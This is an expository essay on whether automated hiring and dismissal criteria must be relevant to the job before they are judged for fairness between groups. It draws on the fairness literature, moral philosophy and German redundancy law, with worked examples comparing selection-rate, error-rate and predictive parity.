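# Must a decision rule make sense before we ask whether it is fair? Automated hiring and dismissal criteria

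## What does it mean to ask whether a decision rule makes sense?

A decision rule makes sense when the features it uses bear on the purpose of the decision. Suppose a track coach picks a team for the next meet by choosing every runner who turns up in blue sneakers. The coach applies the rule to everyone without exception, but it is useless because shoe colour does nothing to help the team win. The example is adapted from *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) textbook on fairness and machine learning.

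The coach's rule of picking runners who wear blue shoes may be fair between groups by the usual measure. Suppose that twenty women and twenty men try out, and half of each group wear blue shoes. The coach takes ten women and ten men. Both groups have a selection rate of 50 per cent, so the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, is exactly 1. An auditor who looked only at that ratio would find no problem. But if shoe colour is unrelated to speed, the coach can expect to pick only ten of the twenty fastest runners, the same as by choosing at random.

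Employers now leave much of this kind of selection to software. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites surveys of US personnel managers in which 26 per cent of organisations used AI for personnel tasks in 2024 and 43 per cent in 2025. Most public argument about such systems has been about bias against groups. Whether they select people on criteria that matter for the work is a different question, and discussing it requires a few terms.

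### Rules, goals and validity

A decision rule is any fixed way of turning information about a person into a decision, whether a person wrote it or a computer derived it from data. A criterion is a feature of the person that the rule uses, such as a test score, a word in their résumé, or whether they wear sneakers. The goal is what the decision is meant to achieve. The target is the measurable outcome that a system predicts as a stand-in for the goal. For example, a university that wants students who will do well academically cannot observe their future performance, so it might use a model to predict their grade averages.

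*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists such pairs for eight prominent systems. Its hiring example is the platform HireVue, where the goal is job performance and the target is job success after joining a firm. The target can differ from the goal, even though the two sound alike, because somebody has to decide what to record as success. It could be a promotion, a good rating from a manager or still being on the payroll after a year, and these are not interchangeable.

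The professional standards for educational and psychological testing define validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses (quoted in Shepard, 2016). A score can therefore be valid for one use and not for another. A runner's time over 100 metres, for example, may be good evidence for choosing a sprinter but poor evidence for choosing a marathon runner. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology revised its official guidance on hiring tests, the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), to be consistent with these standards. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) extends the idea from tests to predictive software.

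For résumé screening, *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the question of whether a decision rule makes sense into two conditions precise enough to test. R(c) denotes the set of candidate c's qualifications that matter for the job.

- If R(c) contains everything in R(d) and something more, a valid screener prefers c to d.
- If R(c) and R(d) are identical, a valid screener treats c and d as equals, whatever else differs between them.

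So relevant qualifications must affect the decision, and irrelevant characteristics must not. The coach breaks both conditions, by passing over fast runners in red and by treating equally fast runners differently because of their shoes. But when one applicant has the degree and the other has the experience, neither has all of the other's relevant qualifications, so the conditions don't determine whom to prefer. Applying them also requires first deciding which qualifications are relevant, and much of the disagreement is about that.

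It makes sense that Castleman and colleagues measure validity and fairness separately, because a screener can treat groups equally and still be bad at choosing candidates. A screener that settled every pair of candidates by tossing a coin would choose members of every group equally often, but it would choose the better candidate only half of the time.

### What "arbitrary" can mean

The natural word for the coach's rule is "arbitrary", which can refer to at least four faults. A decision may be unpredictable, so that applicants cannot prepare because they don't know what will count. It may be unconstrained, as when no rule or standard limits whom a manager can hire. It may be inconsistent, as when two applicants with equivalent résumés get different answers because different recruiters read them. Or it may lack a good reason, even if the rule behind it is public, fixed and the same for everyone.

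The coach's rule is arbitrary only in the sense that it lacks a good reason, since the coach could announce it a month ahead and follow it exactly. A senseless rule is arbitrary in this sense, and the dispute about whether hiring and dismissal rules make sense is about whether there are good reasons for them.

Keeping the meanings apart matters more once software is involved, because automation is very good at removing inconsistency. Barocas and colleagues, who take the contrast between inconsistent and unreasoned decisions from earlier scholarship, point out that automating a policy does not guarantee that the policy was well reasoned. Replacing twenty moody recruiters with one program removes the effect of their moods, but if the program sorts by a criterion that makes no sense, every applicant is now judged by it.

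### How an irrelevant criterion gets in

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three kinds of automation by where the rule comes from. Programmers can code an existing rule, a model can imitate people's past decisions, or a model can learn a rule that predicts a target. An irrelevant criterion can get into each kind in a different way. The dismissal cases below are invented, and so are the hiring cases unless a source is named.

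An employer can code an existing rule without machine learning. It sets minimum requirements, and a program rejects everyone who does not meet them. A pointless requirement is still pointless once coded, but the program applies it at scale. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School said in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Answer to U.S. labor shortage? 'Hidden' workforce* (2021), that half of US companies filter out applicants who have not worked in the last six months or who have a gap of more than six months in their work history. A gap might be informative in some jobs, but the filter rejects applicants for it in every job it covers, including a nurse who spent eight months looking after a dying parent. Fuller also described job descriptions that recruiters seldom update and supervisors hardly contribute to, which helps explain how such requirements survive. The study behind the interview,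 Fuller and colleagues' *Hidden Workers* (2021), reports that companies also reject people who lack a merely desirable qualification or who describe a skill in different words from the job description. In that study's survey of executives in three countries, as Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt relay it, 88 per cent agreed that they lose qualified candidates whose résumés do not match the description exactly.

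A sensible rule can also stop making sense when a programmer turns it into code. Say a firm's handbook prescribes dismissal after five unexplained absences, and the programmer, needing data on absence, counts days without a badge swipe at the office door. A technician who spends a week at a customer's site now has five absences, although nobody at the firm decided to dismiss people for missing badge swipes. Barocas and colleagues retell a similar real case from public benefits, in which software that assessed people for a state-provided caregiver had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded that an amputee had none.

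When a model imitates past decisions, there is no written rule to translate. Machine learning, the family of methods by which computers derive rules from examples, finds a formula that reproduces what people decided before, but the formula may use different criteria from theirs. Barocas and colleagues give the example of essay grading, where a model can come close to teachers' marks by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, which good writers tend to use, without checking whether the essay is coherent. In hiring, suppose that recruiters have long favoured graduates of one good course, and that the course gives all its students the same résumé template. A model of the recruiters' choices may end up scoring the template, which no recruiter cared about. In dismissal, a model can instead copy an irrelevant criterion that people did use. Suppose that in earlier layoffs managers spared the people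 they saw every day, but never wrote this criterion down. A model that reproduces their decisions will give weight to which floor an employee sits on.

When a computer learns to predict a target, it searches old records for whatever goes along with the outcome of interest, and a criterion is kept only if it helps predict that outcome. Barocas and colleagues call this predictive optimization and acknowledge that it is the only kind of automation that directly addresses the demand for reasons. It still has two weaknesses. The first is that a pattern in the records may be a coincidence. A firm with records on sixty past sales hires may find that the chess players among them sold more, then find no such pattern in the next sixty. Developers know this problem well and usually catch it by testing a model on people whose records were not used to build it.

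The other weak point is the target, and testing does not help there. A call centre wants to dismiss agents who serve customers badly and takes long calls as its measure of bad service. The model picks out the agents on the complaints line, whose calls are indeed long. Its predictions are accurate and have no bearing on how well anyone serves a customer. (A criterion that really does predict the goal, for no reason anyone can see, is a harder case. Sneaker colour would be one if the only local shop sold blue pairs in large sizes and runners with large feet were faster.)

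### Three complaints

An applicant rejected by an automated hiring system can object that its criteria have nothing to do with the job, that it treats their group worse than other applicants, or that its procedure gave them no explanation, no appeal and no way to correct a mistake. Public debate often fails to distinguish these three objections.

Each complaint can be justified when the other two are not. The runner in red sneakers can complain only about relevance, as long as the coach explains the rule and hears objections. A lifting test for warehouse loaders may match the real loads and still pass more men than women, which raises the complaint about groups but not the one about relevance. Whether that gap wrongs anyone is a separate question. A typing test for typists may have equal pass rates across groups but freeze halfway through for one applicant, who finds nobody to tell.

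*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) draws similar distinctions. It separates objections about how people fare relative to one another from objections that an institution has failed to give anyone what it owes them, and it treats missing explanations and appeals as a separate cluster of problems. Narayanan also observes that vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits, but he knows of none that has opened its products to an independent audit of validity. If he is right, there is an auditing industry to address complaints about groups but almost nothing comparable for complaints about relevance.

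Job seekers raise all of these complaints on their own. He, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment*, searched posts from 2019 to 2023 on r/jobs, a large online forum, for concerns about fairness and sorted them into four themes. Discrimination by personal attributes is a broader form of the complaint about groups, since it includes attributes that the law does not protect. Improper interpretation of qualifications is close to the complaint about relevance. Power imbalance overlaps with the complaint about having no way to answer back, but covers more. The fourth theme is biased interactions. People who post on a forum are not a representative sample of applicants, so the themes are better evidence that these complaints exist than of how common each one is.

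An experiment suggests that complaints about procedure are not only complaints about mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems each and asked which system in each pair they would rather be judged by. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, what they offered applicants, and whether they wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified people. A right to human review after a rejection raised the chance that a respondent chose a system by about 16 percentage points, and cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent raised it by about 28. If people wanted review only to undo errors, they should have valued it more in systems that made more errors, but its value varied by no more than three points across error rates. The result does not prove that people value a hearing for its own sake, because respondents knew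 only that review was available, not how often it succeeded, and their choices had no real consequences. But it is evidence against the idea that a more accurate system would leave people with nothing to complain about.

### The thesis, and the wider question of legitimacy

The thesis in dispute is that people should judge an automated hiring or dismissal rule first by whether its criteria are relevant to the purpose of the decision, and only then by how it treats groups.

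This is narrower than what Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan hold. They also put a question ahead of fairness between groups, but theirs is legitimacy, meaning whether anyone can morally justify handing a particular kind of decision to software at all. Legitimacy covers relevance and also the goals themselves. Their example is a healthcare system that chose patients for extra care by using an algorithm to predict their costs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick patients of other races, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit. The usual explanation is that cost was a poor proxy for medical need. Barocas and colleagues add that saving money may have been the real goal, in which case the algorithm predicted the right thing for that goal and the objection should be to the goal itself.

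Legitimacy in their sense also includes recourse (whether people can get a different decision by changing something within their power) and contestability (whether they can challenge the decision they got). Wang, Kapoor and colleagues likewise list the lack of contestability as a separate flaw from a mismatch between target and goal. A coach who drops the sneaker rule and times everyone over 100 metres is using a sensible criterion for a sprint team. But if the coach refuses a second run to someone who tripped over a hurdle left on the track, that runner has a grievance about legitimacy that no test of relevance will detect.

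## What makes a feature relevant to hiring or dismissal?

Whether a feature is relevant depends on the purpose of the decision. For example, a 100-metre time helps to choose a sprinter but not a marathon runner. People disagree, however, about who gets to decide the purpose of hiring or dismissal decisions.

### Flutes, medicine and haircuts

Aristotle gave an early version of the idea in the *Politics*. He argued that among people who play the flute together, the best flute should go to the best player and not to the one from the best family, who "will play never the better for that". The best player should get it even if he is plain and low-born, and even if beauty and birth are better things to have than musical skill. To count, those advantages would need to "have a reference to the business in hand" (in an old English translation, *A Treatise on Government*), and they have none.

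Aristotle also objected to letting birth or beauty count even a little, because every advantage would then have to be comparable with every other, such as bodily strength with wealth or freedom. A program that scores résumés makes such comparisons. If it adds two points for a fashionable postcode and one for each year of experience, it treats the postcode as equal to two years of experience.

Aristotle used the flutes as an analogy for public office, where he did give good birth and wealth some weight because he thought a city needs free citizens and taxpayers. He added that fast runners should be honoured at the games but not given a larger share in government. But Aristotle took it as known what flutes and cities are for, and the purpose of a job at a logistics firm is more open to dispute.

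The maxim "treat like cases alike", which also goes back to Aristotle, doesn't settle the dispute. The law professor Peter Westen explained why in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). Any two people are alike in some respects and different in others. Deciding which respects count requires a standard for how people with certain features ought to be treated, and anyone who has that standard can apply it without the maxim. For example, two applicants for a job driving a bus may hold the same licence and support different football clubs. Most employers would call them like cases, but a fan club hiring a driver for away matches might not.

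Bernard Williams thought that an activity could supply the standard for which features are relevant to it. In *The Idea of Equality* (1962) he argued that, leaving preventive medicine aside, the proper ground for giving people medical care is that they are ill, and that this is a necessary truth. Where doctors treat only those sick people who can pay, money becomes an extra condition unrelated to the purpose of medicine. He also imagined a Caligula-like ruler who executes everyone whose name contains three Rs, with no relevant reason for the rule. Williams thought that treating people worse merely because of their skin colour was likewise a bare assertion of will.

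Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that by this reasoning the only proper reason to give someone a haircut is that they need one. A barber may have taken up the trade because he likes conversation, or to pay for his studies. Nozick saw no injustice in such a barber serving the best talkers or the best tippers first, and he didn't think a gardener had a duty to go where the lawns are worst. He asked why the purpose internal to an activity should override the purpose of the person who performs it. He thought Williams had considered only the people who receive care and overlooked those whose labour provides it. An employer can similarly reply that wages are the firm's money, which it may spend for its own reasons.

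Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that how a good should be distributed depends on what a community understands that good to be. On this view, medical care should go to those who need it and luxuries to those who buy them, and it is unjust for success in one area to bring advantage in another, as when a rich family buys a judgeship. Walzer counted many jobs as offices, meaning positions that the whole community has an interest in filling properly. Candidates for an office have a right to be considered on their relevant qualities, but no right to the office itself. This would leave Nozick's barber free to choose his customers but require a hospital to consider candidates for surgeon on their relevant qualities. However, shared understandings can be bad, as when many communities long assumed that surgeons had to be men.

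### Whose purpose counts?

Nozick's argument suggests that relevance depends on the employer's own aims, and Williams's suggests that it depends on the aims internal to the job. A third possibility is that it depends on the aims everyone affected could accept. This draws on T. M. Scanlon's argument in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

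To see how much depends on the choice, suppose that a company's hiring model favours applicants who say they would work unpaid overtime.

If the employer's aims determine what is relevant, and the company wants as much work as possible for its wage bill, the criterion is relevant, but it still has to serve that aim. Applicants who need the job may all say yes, so their answers would not help the company choose between them, and exhausted staff may produce less in ten hours than rested staff in eight. These are questions of fact that the company could settle with its own records.

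If the aims internal to the job determine which features are relevant, the verdict changes. A payroll clerk's job is to pay people the right amount on the right day. A clerk who does that by five o'clock does the job as well as one who does it by nine, so willingness to stay late is irrelevant. It is relevant for a stage manager, because the show may overrun and somebody has to be there when the curtain comes down. But willingness to stay late *unpaid* is not relevant, since working for nothing doesn't make the performance run more smoothly.

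The third answer requires looking at whom the criterion harms. An applicant who collects a child at half past five loses the job, and colleagues hired under the old rules now have to match the newcomers' hours. The company's interest is in saving money on hours it could pay for. Most of the people harmed could reasonably reject the criterion. But the members of a young co-operative who split the profits might all accept it, because they would share what their extra hours earn.

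The disagreement over unpaid overtime is about whether employers may choose staff with the aim of getting free labour, so more data on overtime and productivity would not resolve it.

Each answer has its own difficulty. Defining relevance by the employer's aims becomes empty if people infer those aims from the rule itself. If a coach picks runners in blue shoes, we can always say the coach wanted a team in blue shoes, and then no criterion is ever irrelevant. A rule can fail the relevance test only if the employer states the aim separately, preferably before seeing which criteria the software has found. People within the company may also have different aims. The owner may want profit, the personnel department may want fewer complaints, and the line manager may want someone who won't compete for the manager's job.

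The job-internal answer works best for occupations with a purpose that outsiders recognise, such as nursing or teaching. It is harder to apply to a regional partnerships coordinator, whose job exists because someone at head office decided to create it. The aim internal to that job is whatever the employer had in mind, so the two answers are the same.

Asking what everyone could accept is difficult because every criterion disappoints somebody. Scanlon deals with this by comparing the strength of people's objections. An applicant who cannot lift heavy boxes has a real complaint about being refused a warehouse job, but the boxes have to be moved, and a colleague who has to do the applicant's lifting as well may get hurt. People will often disagree about such comparisons, and an employer cannot interview everyone affected before filling each vacancy.

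For a coach who wants to win, selecting players by shoe colour serves no purpose on any of the three answers, and neither does a hiring model that rewards a résumé template. A critic can call such rules senseless without choosing between Williams and Nozick. Whether an employer who uses a senseless rule owes the rejected applicants anything is a separate question. When a criterion does serve the employer's aim and the critic dislikes that aim, the critic should argue against the aim rather than call the criterion senseless.

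### When the target replaces the goal

A hiring committee can have several purposes and never write them down, but a model that learns to predict an outcome needs one target, recorded for every past employee. Whoever picks that target decides in practice whose purpose counts.

Having to name a target has an advantage, which *When is automated decision making legitimate?* illustrates with research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on housing assistance. Housing authorities that wrote their own priority rules often placed veterans ahead of households struggling to pay rent, and rarely recorded why. If they had been required to name a target, they would have had to say what the assistance was for. The disadvantage is that all of an institution's aims have to fit into one number. An institution can combine them in a composite score, but the same chapter warns that composites soon become unwieldy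 and that people rarely debate them properly.

Decision-makers therefore tend to settle for what Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call a "target of convenience", an outcome for which data already exist. Police forces have records of arrests but not of undetected crime, so software predicts arrests. Employers want good employees, but the data they have are personnel files, which record how long people stayed, how their managers rated them and whether their managers approved them for promotion.

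Length of stay, though, depends partly on whether an employee has better options elsewhere. Ratings depend partly on how visible someone's work is, so an engineer who prevents breakdowns may score below one who repairs them. Manager approval is even closer to a record of whom the manager likes. As the textbook chapter points out, a model trained on a target that only human judgement can supply is imitating that judgement, even if it appears to predict something objective.

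A rule can perfectly predict a target such as two-year tenure and still make hiring worse. Suppose a firm has hired 100 software testers, of whom 40 are good. Rival firms poach the good ones, so only 10 of them stay for two years, while 45 of the 60 weak testers stay. A model that predicted tenure perfectly would select the 55 who stay, of whom only 10 (18 per cent) are good. If the firm chose at random, 40 per cent would be good on average.

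The firm might reply that it would never use a target that runs so plainly against its goal. But a target that goes along with the goal can fail too. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. If a model's scores have correlation *a* with the target, and the target has correlation *b* with the goal, then the correlation between the scores and the goal lies somewhere in the range

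*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

Suppose that the scores correlate at 0.8 with managers' ratings, and that the ratings correlate at 0.5 with the real quality of the work. The correlation between the scores and the quality of the work could then be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. The firm can be sure that higher scores go with better work at all only when the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 0.89. The correlation would be at the low end if the model had learned the part of the ratings that reflects charm and missed the part that reflects work. To find out whether this has happened, the firm would need some other measure of the work.

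A target can also be accurate but wrong for the purpose. The textbook's example is again from policing, where predicting crimes well is not the same as preventing them. Similarly, a firm that wants to keep good employees needs to know what would persuade them to stay, and a model that only predicts who will resign does not provide that information.

A better target could fix all of these mismatches, but it would not resolve an objection to the goal itself, such as the objection to unpaid overtime.

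### Why dismissal is different

An employer has to guess how well an applicant will perform from a few signals, but has a record of an employee's work when deciding whether to dismiss them. This changes which criteria are relevant, even if the purpose stays the same. University grades may be a tolerable substitute for performance the employer hasn't yet seen, but a dismissal rule that still gives weight to grades after six years in the job needs a very good explanation.

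The purpose of the decision often changes as well. When a firm dismisses one person for bad work, the question is whether that person can do the job. In a redundancy, the firm has decided to cut some jobs and may be choosing among people who all do their work competently. It is then distributing a loss, so the relevant features arguably include how hard the loss will hit each person and what each has put into the firm. A machinist with twenty years' service may be no better at the machine than a colleague with five, but has turned down other offers, bought a house nearby and learned equipment that no other company uses. Many people also think that having children should count when a firm decides whom to let go, though nobody expects a firm to hire the applicant with the most children.

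German law has turned that thought into a rule. Section 1(3) of the *Kündigungsschutzgesetz*, the dismissal protection act, applies when an employer dismisses people for urgent operational reasons. In the text that the federal employment agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, reprints, such a dismissal is still unjustified if the employer failed to take sufficient account of four things:

- length of service
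- age
- obligations to support dependants
- severe disability

Eurofound's *Germany* page, part of an EU agency's database of restructuring law, describes the procedure. The employer must first rule out a transfer to another post, including one that would need retraining. It then identifies a pool of comparable employees, applies the social criteria within that pool, and in general may dismiss only those who score lowest. According to Eurofound, the employer leaves out of the comparison anyone whose skills or performance are vital to the company's existence. But the Act itself requires only a legitimate operational interest in keeping the person, which can include a balanced staff structure.

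Some employers turn the four factors into points, which makes the selection a decision rule in the full sense. *2 AZR 42/10* (2011), a judgment of the Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's highest labour court, concerned a firm that compared its manual workers within four age bands. Under the scheme described in the judgment, a worker got one point for each of the first ten years of service and two for each later year, one for each year of age up to 55, four for each dependent child, four for a dependent spouse, another four for being a single parent, and additional points for disability.

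People can agree on which features are relevant and still disagree about how much each should count. In an invented example, two workers are in the band from 35 to 44. One is 44, with fifteen years' service and no dependants, and scores 20 for service and 44 for age, a total of 64. The other is 36, a single parent of two with six years' service, and scores 6 for service, 36 for age and 12 for family, a total of 54. If one of them has to be dismissed, it is the single parent. All of the criteria are relevant to the purpose, but someone could still think the result wrong, because the weights make eight years of age worth as much as two children.

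The scheme ignores how well anyone works, which would look strange in a hiring rule. Haufe's *Punktsystem und Leistungsunterschiede bei Sozialauswahl*, a legal publisher's summary of a 1983 ruling, explains that differences in performance and the burden of absences through illness do not belong in the social selection. They matter only when the employer argues that business needs justify an exception. The court also rejected points tables altogether, because a court has to look at the particular case. The law has since changed, and if the employer and the works council, the employees' elected body, have agreed on how to weigh the factors, courts now check the weighting only for gross errors.

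The age factor shows that a feature's relevance depends on its purpose. In *2 AZR 67/16* (2017), the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that an employee who can already draw a standard old-age pension needs clearly less protection on the age factor than one who cannot. If age counted for its own sake, the oldest worker would always have the strongest claim to stay. Age was a proxy for how badly someone would fare without the job, so it counted for less once a pension meant that greater age no longer indicated greater need.

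In November 2026 the German cabinet adopted a draft law that would let courts end the contracts of very high earners without a special reason, in return for severance pay (business-on.de, *Kündigungsschutzreform*, 2026). It would take effect in 2028 at the earliest. The coalition paper behind it, which the federal government published in July (Bundesregierung, 2026), set the threshold at 1.75 times the income ceiling for pension contributions. The proposal concerns ending contracts rather than choosing among colleagues under section 1(3), but it rests on a similar intuition if it singles out these employees because they can better afford the loss.

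None of the three answers about whose purpose counts explains German redundancy law on its own. The exception for valuable staff serves the employer's aims and the work itself, while the four factors make sense mainly as terms that the workforce could accept. A teaching paper from the Universität Göttingen describes the underlying constitutional conflict as one between employees' interest in keeping their jobs and employers' interest in employing only people who suit them, and only as many as they choose. The law has to limit both interests so that each keeps as much effect as possible.

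Critics can object that the compromise sacrifices too much. Eurofound notes that protecting the most vulnerable workers may conflict with making the company viable again, which the works council may also want, since a bankrupt firm can't protect anyone's job. The appeal to what everyone could accept also has a gap, because "everyone affected" ought to include the unemployed person who would gladly take the vacancy if a weaker performer left. That person may have three children and no savings, yet gets no points. Defenders of the German rule can reply that an employer owes more to people who have worked for it for years than to strangers. That is a plausible moral claim about employment, but it has to be argued for before length of service or need can count as relevant.

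## Why might this question come before fairness between groups?

People who put relevance before fairness between groups may be making a claim about logic, about the order of inquiry or about weight.

- On the logical claim, nobody can tell whether a rule is fair between groups without knowing whether it makes sense, much as nobody can compare two cooks' hourly wages without knowing how many hours each worked.
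- On the claim about order, people who assess a rule should check its relevance first, as an electrician checks that a lamp is plugged in before taking it apart. The first check may save the rest of the work.
- On the claim about weight, a senseless rule is worse than an unfair one, so an employer who can correct only one fault should correct the senselessness.

An argument for one of these claims may not support the others. The electrician starts with the plug because it is easy to check, although bad wiring inside the lamp is more dangerous.

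### A hundred jobs and two rules

Suppose an employer has 100 jobs and 1,000 applicants, 600 of them in group A and 400 in group B. Half of each group is qualified. One rule hires everyone whose phone number ends in 7, which has nothing to do with skill or group. On average it picks 60 people from A and 40 from B, and half of them are qualified. The other rule uses a work test, in which applicants do a sample of the job. It picks 63 people from A, of whom 54 are qualified, and 37 from B, of whom 31 are qualified.

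Auditors have three main ways to compare how these rules treat the groups. Selection-rate parity, also known as statistical or demographic parity, requires that the same share of each group gets a job. Error-rate parity requires that a rule turns away the same share of qualified people in each group and accepts the same share of unqualified people. Predictive parity requires that a hire from one group is as likely to be qualified as a hire from the other. (For a score, the matching requirement is calibration: of the people who score 0.7, 70 per cent turn out well, whichever group they belong to.)

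The table shows the results, along with a second case in which the groups differ in qualifications.

| Qualified applicants in A and B | Rule | Hires from A and B | Impact ratio | Qualified hires | Share of qualified applicants turned away, A and B | Share of hires who are qualified, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 and 200 | Phone number | 60 and 40 | 1.00 | 50 | 90% and 90% | 50% and 50% |
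| 300 and 200 | Work test | 63 and 37 | 0.88 | 85 | 82% and 84.5% | 86% and 84% |
| 400 and 100 | Phone number | 60 and 40 | 1.00 | 50 | 90% and 90% | 67% and 25% |
| 400 and 100 | Work test | 74 and 26 | 0.53 | 85 | 83% and 83% | 92% and 65% |

When half of each group is qualified, the phone rule achieves parity on every measure and the work test doesn't. An auditor who ranked the two rules by parity would choose the phone rule, and the employer would end up with 35 fewer people who can do the job.

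The qualified members of B would choose the work test, which hires 31 of them, compared with 20 under the phone rule. B's total number of hires falls from 40 to 37 only because the work test hires 6 of B's unqualified applicants instead of 20.

An auditor might well approve both rules, since US regulators treat ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign, as a rule of thumb. The audit would then not distinguish a good rule from a useless one. A ratio of 0.88 could also arise by chance. If the employer picked 100 people at random, the result would differ from the 60–40 split by three or more people in most draws. New York City's audit law requires an audit of impact ratios, which measures small differences like this one but not the difference between 50 and 85 qualified hires.

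Relevance and parity don't always conflict. In the example, an employer using a perfect test would hire only qualified people and, because the groups are equally qualified, would hire on average 60 from A and 40 from B.

### When the groups are not equally qualified

Now suppose that 400 of the 600 applicants in A are qualified but only 100 of the 400 in B. The phone rule still has equal selection rates and equal error rates. But two-thirds of its hires from A can do the job and only a quarter of its hires from B can, so managers may form a low opinion of B as a whole. A more relevant rule now produces a wider gap in selection rates. The work test has an impact ratio of 0.53, even though it makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups. A perfect test would hire 80 people from A and 20 from B, for a ratio of 0.38.

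The measures also begin to conflict with one another. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of its qualified members that the rule hires, and *f* the share of its unqualified members that the rule hires. Then the share of the group's hires who are qualified is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, and the rule hires some people of each kind, this share must be higher in the group with the higher *p*. An imperfect rule therefore cannot have error-rate parity and predictive parity at once. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores in 2016. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) explains that calibration and equal error rates are compatible only if the predictions are perfect or the groups have the same rate of good outcomes.

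The employer can know that the work test is relevant without knowing which kind of parity to give up or why so few people in B are qualified. If the reason is that their schools didn't teach the subject, some people will think the employer should do something about the gap, and others will think it is a matter for the schools.

### The case for asking about relevance first

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that legitimacy comes before the comparison of groups, because debating who gets what from an unjust institution wastes time and may even help to keep the institution going. One of their examples is facial analysis software that makes more errors for some racial groups. Making the software equally accurate for everyone would not address the worry that a government will use it to oppress people.

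Only part of this argument about the order of inquiry applies to relevance. The point about wasted time applies, because an employer who hires by phone number should throw the rule away, and any effort put into proving it fair between groups is wasted. The point about strengthening an oppressive institution doesn't apply, because the employer isn't running one, and making an equal number of pointless rejections in each group doesn't strengthen the institution. Barocas and colleagues also warn that many firms find it fairly easy to equalise decisions between groups while leaving the deeper objections unanswered.

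Narayanan applies that warning to vendors of hiring software who advertise their bias audits. He calls making such software fair "a bandage for a bandage". In his view, many employers don't know how to identify good workers, the software helps them avoid admitting it, and the bias audit patches the software. He raises a similar problem with COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones. Narayanan asks whether using the tool to decide who stays in jail before trial would have been just if ProPublica had found no such gap. Someone who thinks it wrong to jail people for crimes they haven't committed would say no.

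The thought experiment shows that parity is not enough, but it does not show that another question comes first. Narayanan also argues that parity has received so much attention because it gives computer scientists a tidy mathematical problem, it fits existing discrimination law, and gaps between groups provoke moral reactions that a missing appeals procedure does not. This suggests that parity came first partly because it was convenient, though that order may still be a good one. He admits that it is hard to test whether the push for fairness has delayed deeper reform or has merely achieved little. He proposes studying the whole organisation that makes the decisions. From that point of view, an audit of validity could be another superficial fix if the employer has never worked out what good performance in the job would be.

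Raji and colleagues, whom Narayanan cites, make a more practical argument in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They examined cases of AI systems that didn't work and classified how they failed. They argued that policymakers and scholars who debate the ethical use of such systems often skip the prior question of whether a system works or does anyone any good.

The reason to check relevance first is that failing this check usually settles whether to drop a rule, while failing the parity check often doesn't. If an employer learns that phone numbers don't predict skill, it should drop the phone rule whatever the impact ratio is. But if it learns that a work test has an impact ratio of 0.53, it still doesn't know whether to drop the test, because that depends partly on how well the test identifies good workers.

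One reason to check parity between groups first is that it takes less time. To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor needs to know only who applied, which group they belonged to and who got the job. To find out whether a test predicts good work, the employer may have to follow its new hires for a year. Some results of a parity check would also end the inquiry by themselves, for example if the rule hired nobody from group B.

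The fairness check might also never happen. If regulators asked for evidence of relevance first, vendors could advertise validity certificates the way they now advertise bias audits, and an office with a small budget might stop at the certificate.

### Can anyone measure fairness without knowing what is relevant?

Coston and Kawakami support the logical claim most clearly. They describe validity as a prerequisite for values such as fairness, because when validity fails, it is hard to assess anything else. They propose that developers first ask whether they can turn a decision into a prediction problem with a suitable target and data. Only if they can should they ask whether the model fits people's values, including non-discrimination, and then whether it will stay reliable as conditions change.

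Whether this is right depends on the fairness measure. An auditor can check selection-rate parity, such as the phone rule's ratio of 1.0, without knowing whether the rule is relevant to the job or even what the job is. To compare error rates, the auditor needs to know who is qualified, and in practice has to rely on a record such as managers' ratings. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, reports that errors in such records vary between groups. Stereotypes can lower the ratings that supervisors give to women and Black employees. Employees from groups with few managers may also get lower ratings where ratings depend on getting along with the boss.

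Suppose managers would rate 50 of the 200 qualified people in B as poor workers, but would rate everyone else correctly. If a model reproduced these ratings exactly, the auditor would find no errors in either group when comparing the model with the ratings, but the model would still reject a quarter of the qualified people in B.

The auditor also needs data on rejected applicants, not only on those hired. An employer knows how well someone works only if it has hired them, so it can't directly count the good workers it turned away. Coston and Kawakami cite a similar problem in consumer lending, where gaps between groups were notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants.

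So error-rate parity depends on a valid measure of who is qualified, but the decision rule itself need not make sense. The table gives correct error rates for the phone rule, even though the rule is senseless. The logical claim is therefore true of the target when the auditor uses error rates or predictive parity, but it isn't true of the criteria.

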